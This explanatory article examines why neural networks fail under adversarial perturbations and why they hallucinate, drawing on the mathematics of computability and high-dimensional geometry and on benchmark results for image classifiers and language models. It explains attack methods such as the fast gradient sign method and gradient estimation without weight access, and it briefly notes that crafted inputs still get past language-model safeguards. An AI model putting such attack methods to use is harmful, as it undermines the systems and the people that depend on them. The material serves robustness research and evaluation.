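# Why neural networks are fragile: adversarial examples, hallucinations and the limits of computation

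## What are adversarial examples and hallucinations?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, which a computer sets by fitting the function to data. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, reconstruct medical scans and write text. Many are very accurate but still fail in unexpected ways. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that a network gives a wrong output. For example, changes too small to see can make a network label a photograph of a peacock as a scorpion. A hallucination is plausible output that is false or unsupported, such as a spot in a reconstructed scan that is not in the patient's body, or a court case that a language model has made up. Engineers treat both as faults to repair, but mathematicians have asked whether some of them follow from limits on what networks, data or computers can do.

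### How a network turns an input into an output

The smallest part of a network is the neuron, or unit. It takes a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the sum. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b). A common choice of σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max{0, z}, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, the input (3, 1) gives the sum 4, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the input (1, 3) gives −2, which ReLU replaces with 0. The nonlinear step matters because weighted sums of weighted sums are still weighted sums, so without it a deep network could do no more than a single layer.

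Units that read the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The number of layers and the number of units in each make up the architecture, which designers usually fix before training. *Deep Learning* (Higham and Higham, 2018) describes a small network that takes the two map coordinates of a site and predicts whether an oil well drilled there will succeed. The coordinates pass through layers of two, three and two units. The first layer has 4 weights and 2 biases, the second has 6 and 3, and the third has 6 and 2, for a total of 23 constants. The last layer outputs one score for "success" and one for "failure", and the network predicts the outcome with the larger score. An image classifier works the same way but is larger, taking a list of pixel values as input and producing one score for each category.

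Training searches for good values of the weights and biases. It uses examples with known answers and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Higham and Higham use ten labelled points, with a target output of (1, 0) for one category and (0, 1) for the other. Their loss is the average over the ten points of half the squared distance between output and target. If p stands for all 23 constants (the weights and biases), one step of gradient descent replaces p by p − η∇Loss(p), where the gradient ∇Loss(p) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size. With large data sets, programs estimate the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at each step. This procedure doesn't guarantee the lowest possible loss. Even with 23 constants, Higham and Higham found that a standard solver sometimes ended at an unacceptable answer.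 The loss in its basic form also measures error only at the training points, not a short distance away from them.

A language model is a network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network takes the tokens so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities by dividing each exponential e^{sᵢ} by the sum of all the exponentials. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. In the first and largest stage of training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next in the training text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives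 a loss of 4.6. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, but it still produces its answers one token at a time.

### Small changes, wrong labels

By the early 2000s, spam and malware writers had learned to evade automatic classifiers. Modern research on adversarial examples began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reversed the training procedure by holding the weights fixed and searching over the image. Given a correctly classified image x and some other label l, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel value in the permitted range. They found one every time, for every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every original correctly and every altered version "ostrich". The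 average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

Their experiments on handwritten digits show that these perturbations do far more damage than random noise. A network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 100 units each misread 1.64% of the test digits. Perturbations computed for this network, with an average distortion of 0.058, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Five other models that had played no part in the search for perturbations misread between 2% and 29% of the altered digits, so the cause can't lie wholly in the accidents of one training run.

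The size of a perturbation r depends on the norm used to measure it. The Euclidean norm ‖r‖₂ is the ordinary length of r, the square root of r₁² + … + r_n². The maximum norm ‖r‖_∞ is the largest absolute change in any single number. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image changes by 0.007, the maximum norm of the perturbation is 0.007, but its Euclidean norm is about 2.7. A claim that a network withstands perturbations "of size 0.01" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

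In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the slow search with a single formula. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, the method changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. On handwritten digits they used ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits legible. A network that had not trained on such images misclassified 89.4% of them, giving its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, but measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019)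 later contradicted this explanation.

The peacock example comes from *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin. They used SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network trained on over a million photographs from 1,000 categories, which correctly labelled the original picture a peacock. An algorithm with access to the network's weights then computed a perturbation that made the network label the picture "scorpion", although it looks the same to the eye. They did the same with "Rottweiler" and "toaster" as targets. They add that the example is not hand-picked, since experiments suggest that almost any image would work.

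A definition of this failure has to distinguish it from ordinary error. If f(x) is the true label of x and h(x) is the network's label, the ordinary error is the probability that h(X) ≠ f(X) for a random input X. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) also defines the robust error, the probability that some Y within distance ε of X has h(Y) ≠ f(Y). The robust error is at least as large as the ordinary error, because Y can be X itself. The digit network had an ordinary error of under 2% and, at quite small distances, a robust error near 100%. Robustness, also called stability, means that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output.

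### Hallucination in images and in language

The word "hallucination" means different things in medical imaging and in work on language models. A magnetic resonance scanner records measurements y = Ax + e, where x is the image the doctor wants, A describes the physics of the scanner and e is noise. Recovering x from y is an inverse problem. To shorten the scan, technicians often take fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many images fit the data equally well. A network trained on earlier scans produces one that looks right. In medical imaging, a hallucination is a detail in that image, such as a vessel or a lesion, that the body does not contain.

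A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement by a language model that reads like a true one. For example, a model asked for the birthday of a little-known scientist may give a plausible but wrong date. When a model summarises a document, any claim the document does not support is also a hallucination, even if the claim is true.

With both adversarial examples and hallucinations, the wrong output looks like any other. The scorpion label can have a high probability, the false lesion has the texture of tissue, and the wrong birthday appears in a fluent sentence. In all these cases, the system's average accuracy is little help in judging whether a particular output is correct.

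Instability concerns how outputs differ between nearby inputs, while falsehood concerns whether one output matches the facts. A function that answers 7 to every question is perfectly stable but nearly always wrong. A language model that gives the same wrong birthday however the user phrases the question has produced a stable hallucination, and merely making the model less sensitive to phrasing would not correct it. Conversely, the digit network read over 98% of unaltered test digits correctly, but small perturbations could change its answers. In image reconstruction, the two failures can occur together, because a small perturbation of the measurements may cause a false detail to appear. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) lists such instabilities, along with misclassification, as effects of adversarial attacks. But a network may also produce a false detail from clean data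 and keep it when the data change slightly. For text, tokens are discrete, so "nearby" needs a separate definition, such as a change of one word or a paraphrase.

### What a computer can and cannot work out

Whether anyone can remove these failures depends partly on what algorithms can do. The standard model of an algorithm is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an unbounded tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, given the current state and the symbol under the head. With unlimited time and memory, a Turing machine can carry out any computation that a digital computer can. A yes-or-no problem is computable, or decidable, if some Turing machine halts on every input with the right answer.

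Some problems are undecidable. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops when run on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the proof as follows.

1. Suppose that some procedure H always answers correctly whether a program p halts on an input x.
2. Write a new program q. On input p, it asks H whether p halts when given its own text as input. If H answers yes, q enters an endless loop. If H answers no, q halts at once.
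3. Run q on its own text. By construction q halts on q exactly when q does not halt on q. That is a contradiction, so H does not exist.

Turing, who is usually credited with proving the halting problem undecidable, actually proved this for closely related problems, such as whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu point out that his paper never mentions halting and that his machines run forever by design. Stephen Kleene gave essentially the argument above in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

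The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. People and programs can still settle the question for many particular programs, and they do. For any ten programs, there is a correct list of ten answers, and a trivial program could print it. So an object can exist even though no general procedure finds it.

Calculations with real numbers add another obstacle, because an algorithm can read any finite number of a real number's digits but never all of them. Suppose a program must print the digits of a sum while it reads the digits of the two numbers being added, which begin 0.2222… and 0.7777…. As long as this pattern continues, the sum may turn out to be slightly below or slightly above 1, so the program cannot safely print even the first digit. Hamkins and Nenu use this example to explain why mathematicians now define a real number as computable if an algorithm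 can produce, for every n, a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of it. Addition causes no trouble under this definition. Whether a problem is computable can therefore depend on how the input is given and what form of answer is accepted.

### Five meanings of "AI cannot"

Suppose that someone claims that AI cannot classify certain images both accurately and stably. The claim might mean any of the following.

Some classification tasks may have no network that is both accurate and stable. If two images closer together than ε belong to different classes, any classifier whose label never changes within distance ε gets one of them wrong, whatever computer it runs on. It is hard to believe that everyday photographs pose this problem, since people recognise them with few errors even after tiny perturbations, as Degwekar and colleagues note. But even when an accurate and stable network exists, a restricted family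 of networks may not include one. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) describes classification tasks for which no network of a given fixed architecture is both accurate and stable, though networks of other sizes are.

For some problems, a stable and accurate neural network exists, but no algorithm can produce it, however much data and computing time the algorithm has. This is similar to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved a result of this kind in 2022, and the University of Cambridge summarised it in its announcement.

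**An algorithm exists but is too slow.** It would need more steps than any machine will ever perform. Degwekar and colleagues construct tasks for which a fast, robust classifier exists but is infeasible to find. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them. They also construct tasks for which the robust classifier itself is too slow to use.

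The training examples may not determine the right function, even for a learner with unlimited computing power. For some tasks, a learner needs far more examples to become robust than to become accurate on unaltered inputs. In those cases, more data would help.

**Present training does not find a good network.** One exists and could be computed from the available data in reasonable time, but current methods arrive at a different one. A new method could overturn this claim. Degwekar and colleagues offer this explanation, as an optimistic reading, for natural tasks such as image recognition. They prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn, the task would yield a cryptographic tool, and they would be surprised if natural tasks did this.

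Experiments on trained networks directly support only the last of these claims, no matter how many of the networks fail. The other claims need a proof or, for the claim about data, at least a careful comparison of learners given more and fewer examples. Each proof relies on assumptions about the task, the networks and the form of the input.

The question behind these distinctions is the last of eighteen problems that the American mathematician Steve Smale proposed in 1998 for the next century: "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Smale wanted a theory more than a proof of a conjecture, and he expected to need several mathematical models of intelligence, as physics does. For problem solving he named two candidates, the Turing machine and the Blum-Shub-Smale machine. The Blum-Shub-Smale machine, which he had developed with Lenore Blum and Michael Shub, is an idealised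 computer that stores real numbers and calculates with them exactly. He thought it was the more important model for understanding the limits of human problem solving. But he conceded that algorithms which work only in exact arithmetic give limited understanding, and he called for models that accept approximate inputs, tolerate rounding errors, use randomness and account for running time.

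## How often do present systems fail in these ways?

Researchers measure the failures of image classifiers by robust accuracy. They choose a norm to measure the size of perturbations and a budget ε, the largest size they allow. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, or 1 minus the robust error, is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε.

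Testers can't try every perturbation. Instead, they run attacks, which are programs that search for a harmful perturbation, and measure the share of images that the network still labels correctly, called its robust accuracy. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. In a small example with 50 photographs from *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a simple attack left one network with a robust accuracy of 58%, and two stronger attacks brought it down to 52%. Published figures are therefore upper limits, unless someone proves that no allowed perturbation can do more damage.

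### Image classifiers under a fixed budget

RobustBench is a public leaderboard for robust accuracy. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ranks it by the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences that add randomness to the network, run an optimisation each time they classify an image, or leave the attacker no usable gradient. Such defences often make harmful perturbations harder to find without removing them.

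The most popular test set is CIFAR-10, which has photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000. A budget of 8/255 in the maximum norm lets every colour value change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range. These are the leading entries, with ordinarily trained networks for comparison.

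| Test set and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | most robust | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | most robust | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
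| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | most robust (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Out of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, the best network labels about 74 correctly even when the attacks alter them. It labels another 20 correctly only when they are unaltered, and it gets 6 wrong even then. The ordinary network is slightly more accurate on unaltered photographs, but it mislabels every one once the attacks alter them.

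The Euclidean result looks better mainly because that test allows smaller changes to the image. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean test's limit of 0.5.

Nearly all the robust networks come from adversarial training, which perturbs the training images with an attack and trains the network to label the perturbed images correctly. The leading CIFAR-10 network was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, a 2024 conference paper, reports a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, which is higher than the figure in the table. That network has a billion parameters (adjustable constants) and was trained on a billion images.

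Even the standard test sometimes overstates robustness. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design reduced its score to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, and an older one from 18.50% to 7.40%. The first-ranked network's score has not been corrected in this way so far, which may mean that it is accurate or only that nobody has found a better attack.

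Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. The table doesn't fully show this, because its robust ImageNet network, which has a higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one, also has a newer and larger architecture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from the leaderboard with ordinary ones. Where there was a published figure for an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, the robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Against the best ordinary network of any kind, the average gaps ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 points, but those gaps also reflect differences in architecture and data. Even the matched figures give only a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because they come from separate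 training runs with different recipes.

Robustness within one limit on pixel changes doesn't guarantee robustness to other changes. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. An ordinary network still labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. The fog changed many pixels by far more than 8/255, which is outside the range those networks had trained on. However, adversarial training does help on average across the full collection of corruptions, which also includes noise and blur.

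### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many people now use image recognition through vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. The companies behind the best-known models keep the weights secret, so an attacker can't compute gradients on them directly, but the models can still be fooled. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) tested altered pictures on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza in terms of elephants. The researchers selected these examples for display, so they show that widely used products can fail this way, but not how often.

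In other tests, which involve no attacker, researchers make harmless changes to a picture or a question about it and count how often the model's answer changes. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) covers shifts of a few pixels, slight rotations, rescaling, and paraphrases and translations of the question. A substantial fraction of answers changed under at least one of these, though this measure gives a higher rate than any single change would. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often failed after a shift of a few pixels, which ordinary cropping can cause.

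Larger models are not reliably more consistent. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a model with 2 billion parameters and one with 8 billion were both accurate on the original pictures. Under several kinds of change to the pictures, the larger model switched its answers about as often as the smaller one, or more often.

The most detailed recent figures come from medicine. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL on sets of magnetic resonance images, asking whether a lesion was on the left, on the right or on both sides. When the same images came in reverse order, GPT-5.4 changed its answer in 22.1% of cases for one type of scan and 28.4% for another, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10.0% and 13.5%. Rewording the question changed between 8.9% and 14.8% of answers across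 the three models. At least one of two conflicting answers about the same images must be wrong, but these rates of inconsistency don't show whether it was the first, the second or both.

*DUAL-Bench* (2025), which measures how often models answer or refuse a request that includes a picture, suggests that newer models are steadier in some respects. Small changes to the picture or the text moved these rates by more than 25 percentage points for GPT-4.1, but by less than 5 on average for the GPT-5 and Gemini families. One exception was GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, whose rate of direct answers fell from 86% to 62% after translation into Chinese. The test does not measure whether models read pictures correctly, so a model that refuses consistently may still misread them.

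Language models also remain vulnerable to inputs crafted to get past their safeguards, as *PHANTOM* (2026) found for recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

Hallucination needs a different kind of test, one that asks ordinary questions and checks whether the answers are true. In short-answer tests, models must answer from memory, and each question asks for a single fact that a grader can check. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes one such test, which Google built on earlier work by OpenAI. In that test, 22% of the answers are dates, 20% are people, 19% are numbers and 15% are places. A reply can be right, wrong or an abstention, meaning that the model says it doesn't know.

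The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% on this test for its model Gemini 3 Pro. That score would be the same whether the model declined to answer all of the remaining 27.9% of questions or invented an answer to every one.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which a company that evaluates AI models launched in October 2026, separates these cases. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Write c for the share of correct answers, w for the share of incorrect ones and u for the rest, which are abstentions and partial answers, so that c + w + u = 1. The test has three scores:

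- accuracy, which is c;
- the hallucination rate, w/(w + u), or the share of incorrect answers among all replies that were not correct;
- the net score, 100(c − w), which runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many incorrect answers as correct ones.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a false answer to half of those questions, not that half of all its answers were false.

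Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

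| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or unanswered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 54 | 11% |

The published scores are whole numbers, so the calculated entries may be off by a point or so, and Fable's hallucination rate by a little more. These possible errors are much smaller than the differences between the models. On 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more incorrect ones. When it doesn't produce the correct answer, it is far more likely than Carbon to give a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

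Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, Fable scores 68 − 22k on 100 questions and Carbon scores 59 − 5k. The two are equal when k is about 0.53. Fable is therefore better for a quiz with no penalty for mistakes, while Carbon is better where a false answer does at least as much harm as a true one does good, as is likely in medicine or law. The net score is the result for k = 1.

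A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful. The lowest rate in the October results, 4%, belongs to another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Since its net score is not among the top three, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. In early September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B with a rate of 1%. A model that small can store few facts, so it presumably got its low rate by declining to answer most questions.

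Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, which makes it possible to test whether models score well because they saw the questions in training. Models that had memorised the public questions should do better on them. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points higher on the private questions, and the scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991.

### From test questions to ordinary use

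Both tests use deliberately difficult questions. SimpleQA Verified draws on questions selected to be hard for GPT-4, and part of the set was later filtered to be hard for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well, according to Epoch AI. A model that answers 28% of these questions wrongly or not at all will fail on a far smaller share of the questions people usually ask. Choosing questions that certain models failed also puts those models at a disadvantage, so newer models will look somewhat more improved than they are.

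Many products now let the model search the web before it answers. Google DeepMind's FACTS suite tests this alongside recall from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that, in the December 2025 results, GPT-5 scored 55.8% from memory and 77.7% with search, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The two parts use different questions, so the gap between a model's two scores doesn't measure exactly what search adds. But Opus 4.5 was 25 points behind GPT-5 from memory and less than 5 points behind with search, which suggests that a model's store of facts matters less when it can look things up. Even with search, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 83.8%.

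The suite's other two parts are closer to everyday tasks. One tests whether answers stick to a document the user supplied, and the three models scored between 62.1% and 69.6%. The other consists of questions about pictures, and none of the models reached 50%. A model can fail on these questions by omitting information as well as by inventing it, so not every lost point reflects a hallucination.

Answers in ordinary use are also longer than a name or a date. If a reply contains 20 factual claims, each with an independent 0.98 probability of being true, the probability that all 20 are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so about one reply in three contains at least one false claim. Real errors are not independent, since one mistake about a person's identity can make a whole paragraph wrong, and many claims are much easier than test questions. But a small error rate per claim can still affect a large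 share of long answers.

The image tests also differ from ordinary use because robust accuracy measures performance under the worst perturbation within the budget, and almost no user's photograph contains such a perturbation by accident. Robust accuracy matters where somebody has a reason to cause an error, for example to get a forbidden picture past a filter. For users whom nobody is trying to attack, the tests with shifted pictures and reordered scans are more relevant.

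### Changes since 2023

Robust accuracy has risen, though slowly on CIFAR-10, the most-studied test. The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench from before 2023 scores 66.56%, and work published in 2023 and 2024 raised the best score to 71.07% and then 73.71%. As of April 2026, the leaderboard had no later entry. Robust accuracy rose more on ImageNet, from 47.60% for the best network of 2022 to 59.68% for one first described in December 2023, and then to 71.0% for the billion-parameter network. Robust networks have also become closer to ordinary ones in accuracy on unaltered images, but Bunzel found that in the most recent year the average robust network was still more than 6 points behind the best ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and more than 13 behind on ImageNet. Ordinary training gives no more protection than it did in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found a harmful perturbation for every network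 they studied.

Language models have improved faster, at least in the period the tests cover. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only 4 of 40 models had a net score above zero, which means that most gave more wrong answers than right ones. The best model scored 13. The top score was 33 in April 2026 and 44 in early September. The October figure of 54 comes from a revised set of questions, but the revision is unlikely to explain the rise, because it removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores.

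This improvement comes partly from better knowledge. Google DeepMind reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. It also comes partly from a greater readiness to abstain. When the test began, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate among the leading models, at 28%, and that GPT-5's rate was over three times as high. Carbon's rate is 11%, and it also has the highest net score.

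The most knowledgeable models have changed less in this respect. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's test, 57%, and a net score of 20, which implies that it answered 37% of the questions wrongly. In early September, before the questions were revised, Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43, which implies about 24% wrong. The number of false answers fell by about a third in five months, largely because the newer model could answer more of the questions. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave a false answer to about 86%, and Fable 5.1 to about 73%.

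## Why can a tiny change to the input flip an accurate classifier?

Small changes to images can reduce an ordinary image classifier's accuracy to zero. This is partly because an image consists of thousands of numbers, and an attacker can change thousands of them slightly so that their effects on the network's score add up. Mathematicians have proved that every accurate classifier must have this weakness for certain kinds of data, but natural images may not be among them.

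### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n + b and outputs "class A" if the score is at least zero and "class B" otherwise. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε lowers the score most by subtracting ε from every input with a positive weight and adding ε to every input with a negative one. The score then falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|), which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε.

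For a 224 by 224 colour image, n is 150,528. If ε is 1/255, one step in an ordinary image file, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, each change moves the score by only 0.00004, but together they move it by about 5.9. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.015. The chosen perturbation is √n, or about 388, times as effective as the random one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers in general withstand random noise better than chosen perturbations, by a factor of the order of √n.

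A shift of 5.9 flips the label only if the original score was smaller than 5.9. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) raises this objection to the linear argument, noting that the change an attacker needs depends on how far the input lies from the decision boundary, where the score is zero. If typical scores also grew in proportion to n, small changes would not flip the label.

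Work by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, included in the survey by Bastounis and colleagues, gives a reason to expect smaller scores. If the weights are random and unrelated to the image, the positive and negative terms of the score mostly cancel, just as random changes do. With every pixel value at 0.5 and weights of 0.01 with random signs, the score is typically about 2, so changing every pixel by one step is more than enough to reverse it. Bartlett and his colleagues proved a result of this kind for ReLU networks with several layers and random weights, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition. But trained weights are far from random, so these theorems make the weakness plausible in real networks without proving it.

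### From linear functions to networks

Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. If f(x) is the score a network gives to the correct class, a small perturbation r changes it to about f(x) + r·∇f(x), so the entries of the gradient take the place of the weights. If the budget limits how much any single input value can change, the attacker can use the fast gradient sign method to lower this score instead of raising the loss. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of r, the best perturbation points directly against the gradient.

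To change the label from A to B, the attacker applies the same idea to the lead, the amount by which A's score exceeds B's. The shortest perturbation that removes the lead has a Euclidean length of about

lead / ‖gradient of the lead‖₂.

If the lead is 10 and its gradient has length 20, a perturbation of length 0.5 is enough to erase the lead. So a network is fragile at an image when its lead is small compared with the gradient, even if it assigns its answer a high probability.

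An attacker who can see the network's weights can compute the gradient quickly, using nearly the same procedure as in training. One who can't see them can estimate the gradient by trying small changes to the input, or compute it on a substitute network and hope that the perturbation also fools the target. The argument holds even for networks that are far from linear overall, because it requires them to be close to linear only over one short step, and stronger attacks take many steps and recompute the gradient after each.

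The weights also give an upper limit on how sensitive a network can be. Take a network with k layers of weights, and write them as matrices W₁, …, W_k. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and the chain rule gives

J = D_kW_k ⋯ D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the nonlinear function σ at that layer. If ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix W can lengthen a vector, and σ has slope at most K, then

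‖J‖ ≤ Kᵏ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖⋯‖W_k‖.

K is 1 for ReLU and 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks. The bound holds at every input, so it also limits the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change. Ten ReLU layers that can each double a vector's length could together magnify a perturbation by a factor of up to 1,024. If each layer's factor were 1, they could not magnify it at all.

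A large bound doesn't prove that a network is fragile, because the next layer may shrink the directions that one layer stretches most. A small bound guarantees that outputs change slowly, so some designers keep each layer's factor below 1. However, a function that changes slowly can't give very different scores to two nearby images from different classes. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such a constraint must reduce accuracy on some tasks.

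### Most points lie near the equator

These formulas explain how an attack works on a given network, but a better network might have larger leads and smaller gradients. Ruling that out would require an argument that applies to all classifiers. Such arguments usually start from a fact about geometry in many dimensions.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate it with a sphere. Take all points with x₁² + … + x_n² = 1, and put those with x₁ > 0 in class A and those with x₁ < 0 in class B. The two classes are hemispheres, and a classifier that reads the sign of x₁ makes no errors. Now pick a point uniformly at random. The n squares add up to 1 and have equal averages, so the average of x₁² is 1/n. Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches a value a to its average divided by a. It follows that P(x₁² ≥ a) ≤ 1/(na), and setting a = n^(−1/2) gives

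P(|x₁| ≥ n^(−1/4)) ≤ n^(−1/2).

With n = 150,528, at most 0.26% of the points lie 0.051 or more above or below the equator, compared with about 95% on an ordinary globe, where n = 3. The true share is much smaller than 0.26%. In high dimensions the height x₁ is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n, here 0.0026, so nearly all the points lie within 0.008 of the equator. Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, so a typical point is several hundred times closer to the other class than to another random point. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set with a reasonable share of the probability is close to almost every point.

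The example is flawed as an explanation of adversarial examples because a point that crosses the equator changes class, so the classifier is right to change its answer. Its robust error, which depends on the true label of the altered point, is zero. But an altered photograph of a peacock still shows a peacock, so a classifier that changes its answer is wrong. Explaining that error requires looking at the distance from a typical input to the nearest input the classifier gets wrong, not to the true boundary between classes.

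### What the theorems assume about the data

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found a case in which the attack never changes the true label. Their classes are two spheres in n-dimensional space with the same centre and radii 1 and 1.3, and their attack moves a point only along its own sphere. They prove that if a classifier correctly classifies a share p of the inner sphere, where p is at least one half, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the lowest share p of a normal distribution.

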